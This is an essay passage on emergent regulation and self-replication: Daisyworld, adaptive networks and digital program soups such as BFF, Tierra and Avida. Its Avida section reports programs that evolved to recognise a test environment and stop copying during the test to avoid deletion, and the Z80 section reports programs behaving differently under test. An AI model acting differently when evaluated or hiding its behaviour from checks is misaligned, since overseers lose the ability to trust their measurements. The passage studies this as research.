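Each colour's cover stays constant only if xβ = γ. Both colours share the same bare ground and death rate, so they must also have the same growth rate. By the last equation, black patches are 20 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 10 °C warmer than white ones, so the two grow equally fast only if their temperatures are equally far from 22.5 °C, on opposite sides. Black patches therefore settle at 27.5 °C and white patches at 17.5 °C, however bright the star is, provided both colours survive.

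Now let the star suddenly become 10 per cent brighter, from L = 1 to L = 1.1. The equations give these values:

| Stage | White cover | Black cover | White patches | Black patches | Whole planet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 40% | 27% | 17.5 °C | 27.5 °C | 21.8 °C |
| Star brighter, daisies not yet changed | 40% | 27% | 24.6 °C | 34.6 °C | 29.0 °C |
| After the daisies adjust | 50% | 18% | 17.5 °C | 27.5 °C | 20.9 °C |

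In the second row, white patches are close to the best temperature. White daisies spread because their xβ is about 0.32, slightly above the death rate, while black daisies, at 0.17, die faster than they grow. As the mix shifts towards white, the planet reflects more light and cools until both kinds of patch are back at their old temperatures. Without daisies, it would have warmed from about 27 °C to 34 °C.

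The planet ends up about a degree colder than before the star brightened. Watson and Lovelock prove that a brighter star cools the planet whenever both colours of daisy survive, because each kind of patch stays at a fixed temperature and the cooler kind spreads.

No daisy aims to regulate the planet's temperature, and nothing in the model compares that temperature with a target. The figure of 22.5 °C appears only in the growth curve. The black daisies' colour even keeps their patches 5 °C warmer than is best for them. Arthur treats the planet's albedo as a product of cumulative selection, but concedes that this adds little here because the changing mix of daisies already explains the albedo.

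In *Daisyworld revisited*, Lenton and Lovelock (2001) measured how much the feedback helps. Daisies with the same albedo as the ground, which don't affect temperature, survive while the star's luminosity (L) is between 0.74 and 1.11. Black and white daisies together survive from 0.68 to 1.50, more than twice the range. Over that wider range, a lifeless planet would warm by 60 °C, while Daisyworld's temperature varies by no more than 11 °C.

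### Two reins

Rein control regulates a variable through two opposed responses, each able to move it in only one direction. A rider similarly steers a horse with two reins because a rein can pull but cannot push. *Daisyworld*, a review by Wood, Ackland and colleagues (2008) of the first 25 years of work on the model, traces the idea to Clynes's work on physiology. A heater alone can keep a room at 22.5 °C if it is always colder outside, but if the weather can also be hot, the room needs a cooler as well. In the model, black daisies warm the planet and white daisies cool it. The hormones insulin and glucagon similarly lower and raise blood sugar.

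The comparison with hormones also exposes a weakness in Daisyworld. Boyle (2025), in *Overlapping attempts to falsify and Darwinize the Gaia hypothesis*, points out that natural selection explains why the body's two opposing hormones act in the right directions. In Daisyworld, the daisy that gains from excessive heat cools the planet only because the modellers built it that way. Wood and colleagues agree that the original model is a special case, uncommon in nature, because each daisy changes its own temperature and the planet's in the same direction.

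Watson and Lovelock had partly anticipated this objection. In one variant, white clouds form above the black daisies, so that black daisies stay locally warm but cool the planet. Both colours then cool the planet, and the black daisies, which cope better with the cold, drive the white ones to extinction. The temperature still stays fairly steady, although below the optimum, because cooling eventually slows the daisies' growth and so limits further cooling. Growth falls off on both sides of the optimum, so this feedback can work whether the daisies warm or cool the planet.

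A peak does not produce regulation everywhere, however. In *ExoGaia*, a model of microbes that alter a planet's atmosphere, the population could stay constant at two temperatures, one below the microbes' optimum and one above it. *Gaian bottlenecks and planetary habitability maintained by evolving model biospheres* (2018) reports regulation at the lower temperature but not at the higher one when the planet needs an insulating atmosphere to be warm enough. If more microbes make the planet cooler, slight warming at the lower temperature increases the number of microbes, which cools the planet again. At the higher temperature, the same warming kills microbes, and the planet heats up further.

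### Species with random effects

Boyle's objection loses some of its force if regulation also appears when nobody chooses which species pull which way. Dyke and Weaver (2013), in *The Emergence of Environmental Homeostasis in Complex Ecosystems*, built a model that assigns the effects at random. In its simplest version there is one environmental variable, E, and life needs it to stay between 0 and 100. Each species j has a random optimum μⱼ on that scale and a random effect ωⱼ, positive if the species raises E and negative if it lowers it. Its abundance follows a bell curve around the optimum:

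aⱼ = exp[ −(E − μⱼ)² / (2 × 5²) ].

E then changes at a rate proportional to

P + Σ ωⱼ aⱼ,

where P is a push from outside, like the brightening of Daisyworld's star. The species do not compete with or eat one another, and their numbers adjust to E almost at once.

Dyke and Weaver started a system of 100 species at E = 10 and steadily increased P. E stayed close to one value while the combined force of the species grew to cancel P. Without the species' effects, E would have risen faster and faster. When P became too strong, E jumped to another value and stayed there for a while.

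With only two species, the chance of a working pair of reins is one in four. One species must raise E and the other lower it, which happens half the time, and the species that raises E must have the lower optimum, which happens in half of those cases. E then rises when it is low, because the raising species is abundant, and falls when it is high.

With many species, the total force rises and falls irregularly as E increases, and a stable point occurs wherever it changes from positive to negative. Adding species at first increases the expected number of stable points, but beyond a certain diversity the number levels off at a value that depends on how wide the habitable range is compared with the species' bell curves. For the values above, the standard formula for zero crossings of random curves gives an average of a little over two stable points.

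As environmental variables are added, the number of stable points grows exponentially, but a randomly started system becomes less likely to keep every variable between 0 and 100 on its way to one of them. In a run with four variables, a large shock knocked the system out of one stable state and it settled in another. Dyke and Weaver compare this behaviour with that of Ashby's homeostat.

Homeostasis in this model is a by-product that needs neither altruism nor selection for regulation. Species become more or less abundant according to how well conditions suit them, whatever effect they have on those conditions. Any benefit they get from the regulation does not explain why it occurs. In a pair of reins, for example, the species that raises E has the lower optimum, so at the balance point it pushes E further from the value that suits it best.

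### Where regulation breaks down

Species regulate their environment because they tolerate only a limited range of conditions, but this also limits how large a disturbance they can counter. In Dyke and Weaver's model, a large enough push moves E past the point where the species' opposing force is greatest. Their resistance then weakens as E moves further, so negative feedback gives way to positive feedback. Something similar happens on Daisyworld when the star brightens to L = 1.50. The last white daisies die and the planet heats up abruptly. According to Lenton and Lovelock, the star must then dim to about L = 1.16 before white daisies can return.

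The system becomes fragile before that limit. Lenton and Lovelock repeatedly removed half of the daisies at different levels of brightness (L). Over most of the range, the temperature recovered most of the way within about two population cycles. Just before L reached 1.35, this took 11 cycles, and at about 1.35, removing half the daisies killed the rest.

Wider tolerance doesn't always help either. Wood and colleagues describe work by Dyke and Harvey in which daisies that could grow over a wider range of temperatures regulated the planet over a narrower range of brightness. More daisies of the unhelpful colour survived near the limits and interfered with the others.

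The sign of the feedback matters just as much. In 1991 Keeling added "kudzu" to the model, a plant as dark as the black daisies but that grew best at 33 °C. It outgrew and displaced the black daisies on warm patches, then warmed the planet until the white daisies died too, and eventually nothing survived. Each kudzu plant benefits from warming its surroundings, at least for a time, but that warming makes the whole system fail.

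Robertson and Robinson made a related objection in 1998. They let daisies evolve towards preferring the current temperature, and even slow adaptation weakened the regulation. Lenton and Lovelock replied that this model allowed life to flourish near absolute zero. When they limited how far growth could adapt, some homeostasis returned. Wood and colleagues also note that organisms that could adapt perfectly to any conditions would not need to regulate their environment. These points answer the objection well for planets, where chemistry limits what life can tolerate, but the parts of an artificial network may not have comparable limits.

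Delays can prevent feedback from keeping a system steady even if the feedback has the right sign. Wood and colleagues report that DeGregorio and colleagues made daisies' growth depend on past temperatures as well as present ones. With one form of delay, the temperature began to oscillate permanently once the delay reached roughly 1/[γ(1 − γ)], where γ is the death rate, or about five time units when γ is 0.3. The ARPANET's traffic swung between two links for a similar reason, since its nodes reacted to delays that their own routing choices then changed. Dyke and Weaver avoid this problem by assuming that species respond much faster than their environment, and they list the assumption among the limits of their result.

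Sudden changes are harder to adjust to than gradual ones. *Maximisation Principles and Daisyworld* describes a version of Daisyworld on a grid of 200 by 200 cells, where the daisies' albedo can mutate. The star brightened in steps of 10 per cent of its original output. The daisies adjusted to the early steps within 10,000 simulation ticks, but later steps killed enough of them to leave deserts. The deserts at first absorbed even more energy, and paler daisies took up to 50,000 ticks to recolonise them.

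Regulation also depends on how the parts are connected. If heat spreads perfectly across Daisyworld, black and white patches have the same temperature and neither colour has an advantage in any climate. If no heat moves between patches, the coexistence of the two colours also fails to regulate the temperature. On a grid, the simplest two-colour version regulates the temperature only if daisies seed nearby ground. When von Bloh and colleagues made random cells infertile in their own version, regulation barely changed until about 41 per cent were infertile. The remaining vegetation then broke up into separate areas and regulation began to fail.

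Dawkins's cheats were less dangerous than he expected. Lovelock added grey daisies that grew faster because they produced no pigment. They flourished in good conditions but declined when the temperature moved away from the optimum, and the black and white daisies then corrected it. In a later model by Wood and colleagues, both colour and preferred temperature could evolve, and more harmful cheats appeared by themselves, such as dark daisies that preferred heat. These cheats spread until the population collapsed, and then areas that happened to contain few of them recovered and expanded. Life survived this cycle, which repeated every few hundred generations.

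*Notes from the Greenhouse World* (2009) removes another possible advantage. The organisms in its model collectively determine the climate they prefer, and no communities smaller than the whole biosphere compete. Organisms can still ruin the atmosphere for one another, but less easily than critics of the Gaia hypothesis implied.

These results show that regulation survives many changes to the model, but not how common it is in nature. Wood and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have engineered special cases on both sides of the argument. *Exo-Daisy World* (2024), which makes the star flicker at random, still treats Daisyworld as a toy model. A laboratory version would be more informative. In *A synthetic microbial Daisyworld*, Maull, Pla Mauri and colleagues (2024) designed one with two strains of the bacterium *E. coli*, one to make its surroundings more acidic and the other to make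 them less acidic. In simulations, the design produced a wide zone of stable acidity, but the paper did not test it in living cells.

### Networks that change their own links

The daisies affect one another through a shared environment, according to fixed rules. In many networks, the connections also change. *Adaptive Coevolutionary Networks* (Gross and Blasius, 2007) defines a network as adaptive if the states of its nodes affect its links and its links affect those states. For example, traffic jams lead planners to build roads, which then change the traffic.

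Gross and Blasius find four phenomena that recur in adaptive networks across many fields: complex patterns of links, self-organisation that depends little on the starting point, the division of similar nodes into distinct classes, and complicated dynamics in which states and links change together. They do not claim that these phenomena preserve the network. In a power grid, for instance, a heavy load can make a line fail, but over a longer period it may lead engineers to add another.

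Their clearest case of self-organisation comes from Bornholdt and Rohlf. Each node in that model is on or off, depending on the signals it receives from other nodes. The researchers let the network settle into a repeating cycle or some other long-term behaviour, then watched one randomly chosen node. If the node changed state, it lost a link, and if it stayed frozen, it gained one. For a network of N nodes, the average number of links per node approached

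K = 2 + 12.4 N^(−0.47),

whatever the starting network. This is about 3.4 for 100 nodes and 2.2 for 10,000.

In very large networks, nearly every node is frozen when K is below 2, and nearly every node changes when it is above 2. A node's own activity therefore indicates whether K is above or below 2, so a rule that uses only local information can regulate the overall number of links. At K = 2 the network is in a critical state, on the boundary between frozen and chaotic behaviour. Some biologists argue that networks of genes or nerve cells must be near such a boundary to work properly.

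A critical state is not necessarily safe. Gross and Blasius also discuss the Bak–Sneppen model of evolution, which repeatedly replaces the least fit species and randomly changes the fitness of its neighbours. One replacement can set off others, in avalanches of every size. Bornholdt and Rohlf's rule would return a network to about two links per node even if that made the network more fragile.

*Global adaptation in networks of selfish components* (Watson, Mills and Buckley, 2011) studied units that adjust their connections selfishly. Each unit increases its own utility, a number that measures how well its situation suits it, and takes no account of the network as a whole. (This is the computer scientist Richard Watson, not Andrew Watson, who worked on Daisyworld.)

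A Hopfield network, a simple neural network that the same researchers use in related work, makes the mechanism easy to follow. Each unit has a state s of +1 or −1. A link with weight wᵢⱼ is positive if units i and j do better in the same state and negative if they do better in opposite states. The utility of unit i is

uᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ.

If the links are symmetric and units switch one at a time whenever it benefits them, the network settles into a state where no unit can gain by switching alone. This state is usually a compromise, because satisfying one link may mean violating another.

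Now let each unit also make small changes to its links. Increasing wᵢⱼ by a small amount ε changes the unit's utility by ε sᵢ sⱼ. It therefore pays to strengthen a link between units in the same state and to weaken a link between units in opposite states:

Δwᵢⱼ ∝ sᵢ sⱼ.

This is the same as Hebbian learning, a rule that neuroscientists often summarise as "cells that fire together wire together". Designers of neural networks choose this rule to create a memory, but here it results from each unit acting to improve its own position.

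If the network settles many times from different starting states, its links come to record the combinations that occur most often. It becomes an associative memory, which can restore a whole stored pattern from part of it and combine parts of different patterns. Watson, Buckley and Mills tested this in *Optimisation in ‘Self-modelling’ Complex Adaptive Systems* on problems equivalent to colouring the nodes of a network so that linked nodes differ, and to dividing tasks among many workers. The networks reached better arrangements than they had visited before, because they generalised from the earlier ones.

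Watson, Mills and Buckley report that a network with this kind of positive feedback on its links resolves the original constraints more effectively, so these arrangements were not better merely because the units had changed their preferences. Watson, Mills and colleagues, in *Individual and Global Adaptation in Networks*, extend the comparison to genes, ecosystems and societies. Buckley, Lewens and colleagues (2024) conclude that natural selection may not be the only natural source of spontaneous adaptive organisation.

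Restoring patterns matters more for survival than solving puzzles. If someone scrambles a few units in an associative memory, the others can restore them, which looks much like self-repair. But Hebbian learning reinforces whatever the network does often, so it would strengthen a harmful pattern just as readily if the units kept settling into it. The units' utilities are also explicit goals, although none of them concerns the network's survival.

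### From a stable whole to a self-preserving one

Daisyworld meets the definition of survival-oriented behaviour at the regulation step. The daisies' response grows with the disturbance, and they would die if the temperature left their range. The feedback also keeps them alive at levels of brightness that would otherwise kill them. An observer judging only by these effects might conclude that the planet protects its life.

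However, the explanation lies entirely in how individual daisies grow. When the star is so bright that losing half the daisies would be fatal, each patch still follows the same growth curve as in safer conditions. The daisies don't build up a reserve or react to the risk of collapse. Kudzu follows the same kind of rule but destroys the system. The outcomes differ because of the combination of colour and preferred temperature, so a stable whole is not evidence that its parts respond to threats to the whole.

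The stability of a real system may not come from the parts that depend on it. James Kirchner distinguished a weak form of the Gaia hypothesis, in which life has some stabilising effect on the Earth, from a strong form, in which life's interactions with its surroundings are the main stabiliser of the climate. In *A whole-planet model of the Earth without life for terrestrial exoplanet studies* (2026), non-living processes alone keep the simulated planet's surface temperatures habitable for 4.5 billion years. The model simplifies ocean chemistry, which life alters on the real Earth, but its result makes a long habitable history weak evidence that life kept the planet habitable.

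## Can self-copying programs arise that nobody wrote?

Daisyworld's flowers regulate their planet only because they reproduce, and the model has their reproduction built in. Most experiments with evolving computer programs also start with reproduction built in, because a programmer writes the first replicator, a pattern that causes copies of itself to be made, and evolution then modifies it. If replicators can also arise from random code, natural selection could begin among programs without anyone writing a goal or the first replicator. How surprising that would be depends on how much of the copying the programs do themselves and how much the experimenters' rules do.

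### Early program soups

In 1953 Nils Aall Barricelli, a pioneer of artificial life, filled a row of 512 memory cells on an early computer with numbers. Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence*, describe his rules and repeat some of his runs. At each step a number n places a copy of itself n cells to the right, or to the left if n is negative. If the copy lands where another number stood a step earlier, that number determines where a second copy of n goes. Some numbers formed groups that reproduced as units. Some groups could reproduce only beside a host, like parasites, and some repaired themselves after damage. Nobody designed these groups, but Barricelli built copying into the rules for every number, whatever its value.

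Later experimenters left more of the work to the programs. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, describe several such systems before reporting their own. In Walter Fontana's "Turing gas" of 1990, each program is a function that takes another function as its input and produces a third. When f and g meet, the result is

f + g → f + g + f(g),

and the system deletes one of the three to keep the population constant. The whole gas often converged on the identity function, which returns whatever it receives. When two identity functions meet, they produce a third. This is a replicator, though such a trivial one that some experiments excluded it.

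In Coreworld, also from 1990, programs share one memory and use up a local supply of energy as they run. Replicators of two instructions often took over, with one instruction copying and the other starting a new process. When the researchers planted a longer working replicator, it failed to spread, and its own copying errors eventually wiped it out. A replicator therefore needs to withstand copying errors to last.

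Pargellis's Amoeba system starts from random instructions and has produced replicators since the 1990s. *Spontaneous Generation and Colony Formation in the Amoeba World* (2000) reports a version in which a random program should need nine essential instructions to copy itself. Members of some colonies had only seven, because neighbours shared instruction pointers, which mark the instruction a processor runs next. Greenbaum and Pargellis (2017), in *Self-Replicators Emerge from a Self-Organizing Prebiotic Computer World*, found that replicators in a later version arose after the code had stopped being random. Some instructions first became more common than others, then short sequences spread through memory, and finally these sequences combined into replicators.

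### Random programs joined in pairs

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues filled a "primordial soup" with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. The programs are in BFF, an extension of a deliberately minimal programming language. Only 10 of a byte's 256 possible values are BFF instructions. Zero has a special role in loops, and the other values do nothing when executed.

Each round, or epoch, has four steps:

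1. The system pairs programs at random.
2. It joins each pair into a single string of 128 bytes.
3. It runs the string from the first byte until the program stops or has read 8,192 characters.
4. It cuts the string in half and returns both halves to the soup.

BFF programs have no outside input or output. They read and write the same string that contains their instructions, so running a pair can rewrite either half. Random mutations also change bytes at a default rate of 0.024 per cent. Nothing in the system scores the programs or rewards them for copying.

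One replicator that arose in the soup uses two movable markers, a read head and a write head. Both start at position 0. Positions wrap round, so moving left from 0 leads to 127, the last byte of the partner's half. The replicator then repeats four instructions:

1. Move the write head one position to the left.
2. Copy the byte at the read head to the position of the write head.
3. Move the read head one position to the right.
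4. Unless the read head is on a zero, go back to step 1.

The first pass copies the byte at position 0 to position 127, and the second copies the byte at position 1 to position 126. After 64 passes, or 256 instructions, the right half contains the left half in reverse order. This replicator is a palindrome, with the same instructions in reverse at its other end, so the reversed copy is identical to the original.

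When the replicator runs first, its partner's contents make no difference, because the replicator overwrites them with a copy of itself. If S is the replicator and F is any other program, the result is S + F → 2S. But when the replicator is in the right half, its partner runs first and may destroy it.

### How to recognise a takeover

A replicator is hard to spot among 131,072 programs, so the researchers looked for signs that one had taken over. They gave every byte a tag recording when and where it entered the soup, and programs copied the tag along with the byte. The soup started with about 8 million different tags. Without a takeover, the number fell gradually to about 3 million, where new tags from mutations balanced the loss from accidental copying. During a takeover, the number dropped suddenly and a few tags came to dominate.

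They also introduced a measure called high-order entropy:

high-order entropy = H − K/n.

H is the average number of bits of information in a byte, ignoring the bytes around it. K is the length of the shortest description of the soup, and n is the number of bytes in it. Nobody can calculate K exactly, so the researchers used the size of the soup after a standard program compressed it. Random bytes carry 8 bits each and do not compress, so a random soup scores about 8 − 8 = 0. Now suppose copies of one program fill the soup, and the program contains 16 byte values in equal numbers. Each byte carries 4 bits on its own, but the soup compresses to almost nothing, so the score is close to 4.

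The team ran four versions of the experiment 1,000 times each.

| Version | Epochs | Runs with a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Random programs | 16,000 | 40% |
| Random programs | 128 | 0.3% |
| Random programs and one hand-written replicator | 128 | 22% |
| Random programs, no mutation, fixed sequence of pairings | 16,000 | about 50% |

Few soups seem to have contained a replicator from the start, since a planted one often took over within the same 128 epochs (second row). Replicators also arose without mutation (last row). Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arose mainly because programs rewrote themselves and one another.

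In one run traced byte by byte, the first replicator appeared at about epoch 2,355. It could not handle zeros, which then spread through the soup until a new family of replicators took over. The run illustrates a limit of the method, since a takeover shows that a replicator has spread but doesn't rule out earlier ones that died out.

### Finding replicators and spreading them

In July 2026, a team that included two of the original authors separated a replicator's first appearance from its later spread (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, *BFF*). Their test detects replicators directly. It joins a program to random bytes, runs the pair, and takes the right half of the result. It then joins that half to new random bytes and runs the new pair, continuing for five generations. The test repeats this nine times and counts how many of the 64 positions keep the same byte in at least three of the results.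 A program that scores 48 or more counts as a replicator. The threshold is below 64 because a working replicator may leave some unimportant bytes uncopied.

The researchers then compared the soup with generating random programs and testing them one at a time. The table shows how many programs each method tested on average before it found a replicator.

| Method | Programs tested |
|---|---|
| Random sampling, all byte values equally likely | 29 million |
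| The soup | 5 million |
| Random sampling, with the byte frequencies that the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
| Random sampling, half instructions and half other values | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The value 64 makes it easier for the two heads to start 64 positions apart. Each byte then goes to the matching position in the partner, so the replicator does not have to align the heads first.

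Each interaction can change two programs, so the soup's 5 million tests came from 2.5 million interactions. The soup needed about 53 times as many tests as the best sampling method. Knierim and colleagues give a factor of roughly 25, but they appear to count interactions instead of tests.

The team concludes that interaction is not an unusually powerful way to search for replicators. That seems right, although the soup does beat random methods that use no information about replicators. It is about six times as fast as sampling all byte values with equal frequency. The team also tried changing a few bytes at random each time, at rates similar to those in the soup. With all values equally likely, this took 440 million tests when one byte in 100 changed each time, and 200 million when one in 50 did. Random changes beat the soup only when the experimenters chose suitable frequencies. The fastest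 methods therefore rely on some knowledge about replicators, such as which values are instructions and how far apart the heads should start.

As the soup runs, its byte frequencies shift, and this shift alone makes replicators much easier to find. Sampling with the soup's late byte frequencies finds them 17 times as fast as sampling with equal frequencies. Greenbaum and Pargellis saw a similar shift at the start of their runs. A system can therefore make replicators more likely before it contains any, without any selection for replication.

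A self-copying program can spread only by interacting with other programs, because a program that mutates alone has nowhere to put a copy. If any two programs can meet, the number of epochs a successful replicator needs to take over at least half of the soup grows only logarithmically with the soup's size. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also placed programs on a 240 by 135 grid and let them interact only with near neighbours. The takeover then spread outwards as a wave, which is slower but allows different replicators to coexist and compete.

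Knierim and colleagues confirmed the difference by restricting how programs could assemble longer sequences from shorter ones. They cancelled interactions that joined pieces that had too long a history of earlier joins or came from too many sources. Replicators still appeared, somewhat later under the tightest limits, but they no longer took over.

The later team mainly used a BFF dialect in which the read head moves automatically after each copy, so a replicator needs only three of the four instructions in the loop described above. The figures in the table are therefore not corrections to those from 2024. The team reports very similar results in several other dialects.

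### Why some languages produce no replicators

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also found that no self-copying programs arose in the soup when they used SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction. The computer reads three numbers, a, b and c, and subtracts the value at address b from the value at address a. If the result is zero or less, it jumps to address c, and otherwise it goes on to the next three numbers. This instruction is enough for any computation, including copying.

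The shortest SUBLEQ replicator the team could write is 60 bytes long. They wrote a 25-byte one in a variant whose instruction reads four numbers. In both languages, replicators often took over quickly when the team planted one, but otherwise the soup stayed almost completely random through billions of executions.

Length is part of the reason no replicator arose in SUBLEQ. There are about 10⁶⁰ possible sequences of 25 bytes, so random mutation has practically no chance of finding a particular one. Other sequences would also work, but apparently too few to make a difference. By contrast, a version of the language Forth has a one-byte replicator, and replicators took over within 1,000 epochs in almost every run in that language. The team regards length as critical but probably not the only factor. Another may be that running SUBLEQ programs did not shift the soup away from randomness, so a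 replicator never became more likely to appear.

Researchers have measured such odds in Avida, a system that runs evolving programs on simulated processors. *Origin of life in a digital microcosm* (2017) reports that of all 209 billion possible programs of eight instructions, 914 were replicators, or about one in 230 million. No shorter program could replicate. *From Entropy to Information* (2015) reports 58 replicators among a billion random programs of 15 instructions, or about one in 17 million. The longer programs had better odds, presumably because there are more ways to fit the necessary instructions among unnecessary ones. The odds depend on the share of possible programs that replicate, and the length of the shortest replicator is only a rough guide to that share.

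The share of programs that copy themselves depends on how the designers define the instructions. *From Entropy to Information* points out that replicators would be very easy to find if a single letter meant "replicate the entire sequence it is in".

Computing power does not guarantee replicators either. Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025), in *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, constructed a system that can carry out any computation but provably cannot support non-trivial self-replication. In it, small processors move along a row of cells, reading and writing as they go. Each processor marks the cells it leaves, and any processor that enters another's territory stops. Processors cannot pass information to one another, so none can build a working copy of itself.

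The proof needs a definition of self-replication that excludes spreading alone. Cotler and colleagues observe that dye spreads through water, but nobody would call it a self-replicating organism. Their definition requires a bounded pattern that goes through a sequence of changes and produces any number of copies that go through the same sequence. Copying is much easier in BFF than in their system because every pairing gives the running program access to its partner's memory.

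### Copies that withstand damage

Once self-copying programs exist, some leave more working copies than others. But if a programmer wrote the first one, its ability to evolve might come from the way it was written, as *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (2015) points out. Experiments that start without a hand-written self-copying program avoid this problem.

*Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes, in the machine code of the Z80, a real processor. The first replicators to dominate wrote themselves into their partner's memory two bytes at a time. They had no loop, so the copying code filled the entire program and a mutation almost anywhere could damage it. Replicators that used a built-in instruction for copying a whole block of memory later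 replaced them. These needed only a few bytes of copying code, and they still replicated correctly more often than the earlier kind after the researchers changed one, four or eight bytes at random.

When the team removed the block-copy instruction and its close relatives, a loop that copied programs one byte at a time evolved instead, without any program detecting the removal. This loop was less robust than block copying but more robust than the first replicators.

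This experiment did include a reward for calculation. Each program was given a polynomial, and a correct answer raised its chance of interacting from 30 to 100 per cent. As the early replicators spread, the soup solved fewer polynomials, because programs that could only copy themselves overwrote programs that could calculate but not copy themselves. The number solved rose again after block copying left room for arithmetic. In runs without the reward, the change to block copying still happened, but more slowly, and the byte-by-byte loop did not take over within ten million epochs.

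Other systems have produced different kinds of protection. In one of Agüera y Arcas and colleagues' Forth experiments, all the code shares a single long memory and execution can start anywhere. Replicators there tend to carry a long stretch of idle code before the part that copies. Starting in the middle of the working part usually causes an error, and the idle code makes such a start less likely, though it also slows copying. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar effect in programs that researchers evolve to solve problems. The programs fill up with code that does nothing, because a random change is then less likely to alter important code.

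Like the quartz grains in beach sand, these programs are tough but do not respond to danger.

### Parasites in Tierra

In 1990, the biologist Tom Ray created Tierra, a population of programs on a simulated computer. He started it with a single hand-written program of 80 instructions. This ancestor finds its own beginning and end, reserves memory for a daughter program, copies itself there, separates from the copy and repeats the process endlessly (Ray, 1995).

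Forty-eight of the 80 instructions do nothing when the processor reaches them, but in groups of four they serve as labels. To find its copying procedure, a program gives a label, and the system searches nearby for the complementary one, which may be in a neighbour's code.

Parasites exploited this feature. A parasite has no copying procedure, but its label matches the one on a neighbour's copying procedure, so its processor runs the neighbour's code, which copies the parasite. A typical parasite has 45 instructions, so copying it takes less time than copying an 80-instruction host. A parasite cannot reproduce without hosts nearby.

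Lehman and colleagues report that the next programs to evolve had labels that no longer matched, which made them immune until parasites with new labels got round the immunity. Hyper-parasites then appeared, which captured a parasite's processor and used it to copy themselves. Some programs came to depend on running code in identical neighbours, and cheats captured processors passing between these cooperators.

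Immunity to parasites spread in Tierra because programs with vulnerable labels left fewer descendants. It is a defence, but not a response by any individual, since no program changed its labels when a parasite arrived. A hyper-parasite comes closer to responding to a threat, because what its code does depends on whether a parasite's processor has entered it.

Ray did not reward any of this behaviour. He thought that under artificial selection, in which an experimenter decides what counts as success, organisms are not "free to invent their own fitness functions". In Tierra, a program succeeded if its copies remained, and what that required depended largely on the other programs.

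### Programs that stopped copying during a test

A more striking response to a threat arose by accident in Avida. Experiments there also usually start from a hand-written ancestor, and programs that perform certain computational tasks receive extra processor time, so they copy themselves faster. According to Lehman and colleagues, Charles Ofria wanted to study how programs become robust to mutation without this speed advantage interfering. He therefore set the system to pause whenever a mutation occurred, measure the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and delete the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent.

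Copying rates stayed constant at first, then started to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always gave the programs the same inputs. Some programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs and to copy quickly the rest of the time. They passed the test because they appeared not to replicate.

Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. The copying rates still rose, because programs evolved that performed the rewarded tasks only some of the time. A program that did so half the time had an even chance of looking slow in the test. He solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing any program that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

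Stopping on the test inputs is survival-oriented behaviour because the programs responded to a sign of danger before any were deleted, which made them more likely to remain. It also has a function in Hermida and Okasha's sense, because it became common by preventing deletion.

Each program had a fixed response to a particular set of inputs and did not need to represent the test or its purpose. When Ofria changed the inputs, mutation and selection had to produce a new response over later generations. Only the population could adapt, so the case does not show planning by an individual program.

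A related pattern appeared in Cicala and colleagues' soup, which had no hand-written ancestor. In some runs, they lowered a program's chance of interacting for every instruction it used during the arithmetic test. Programs evolved that distinguished the test from an ordinary pairing and ran different code in each. This saved steps rather than hiding anything, but it shows that such a distinction can evolve from random code.

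### What the designers supplied

None of these systems started with nothing. Their designers supplied different parts of the process.

| System | First replicator | Reward for anything other than copying |
|---|---|---|
| Tierra | Written by hand | None |
| Avida | Usually written by hand | Processor time for tasks |
| BFF soup | Arises from random code | None |
| Z80 soup with polynomials | Arises from random code | More interactions for correct answers |

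All four have instructions that make copying easy. BFF replaces the original language's input and output commands with commands that copy a byte from one head to the other. Nobody arranged these commands into a loop, but the loop needed for self-copying is short. SUBLEQ has no copying command, and its replicators are much longer.

These systems also run programs automatically. The BFF soup executes every pair, whether or not either program has done anything useful, and Tierra gives each program an equal slice of processor time. On an ordinary computer, by contrast, a file does nothing until a person or another program runs it.

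Limited space makes self-copying programs compete. The BFF soup always contains the same number of programs, so a new copy has to replace an existing program. Tierra instead has a "reaper", which removes the oldest programs and those that make the most errors. Ray told the University of Delaware's magazine Messenger that without the reaper, the creatures would live forever and leave no room for new ones.

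Finally, Ashford and colleagues note that BFF relies on a fixed interpreter, the program that carries out the instructions. A replicator can overwrite its neighbours, but it cannot break the interpreter, change the pairing rules or use up the electricity. Taylor (1999) criticises Tierra-like models on related grounds in *From Artificial Evolution to Artificial Life*, including the lack of competition for matter or energy. These programs don't need to maintain a body or find energy, which is much of what an organism must do to survive.

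The experimenters also adjusted their systems until replicators appeared. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put BFF code in a single long memory, looping replicators arose only after they moved the two heads' starting positions apart. They found no set of Forth instructions that worked unchanged both in pairs and in a long memory. The results therefore show that replicators can arise in suitable systems, but not how common such systems are.

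Even so, "without an explicit goal" is a fair description of the BFF soup. The copying loop contains no target for the number of copies, and no rule in the soup favours programs that copy themselves. The researchers hoped for replicators and chose favourable conditions, but they did not write a replicator or reward one. The soup reaches the self-copying step of the scale because any copies that remain after a loss can keep overwriting their partners.

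There is weaker evidence that defence against threats can arise without anyone writing it. BFF replicators spread without detecting danger, and a partner that runs first can destroy them. The clearest example of programs evolving to avoid removal comes from Avida. Nobody wrote the avoidance itself, but people wrote the ancestor program, and the avoidance evolved only after Ofria had rewarded fast copying and added a test that deleted fast copiers.

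## What has happened in real computer networks?

Most survival-oriented behaviour in working computer networks comes from goals that engineers or programmers wrote in. These networks repair themselves all the time, sometimes get stuck in states that nobody designed, and in a few cases have hosted programs that copied themselves from machine to machine. Unlike a soup of self-copying programs, where experimenters control every condition, these networks carry other people's traffic, and engineers intervene when something goes wrong.

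### Repair that engineers designed

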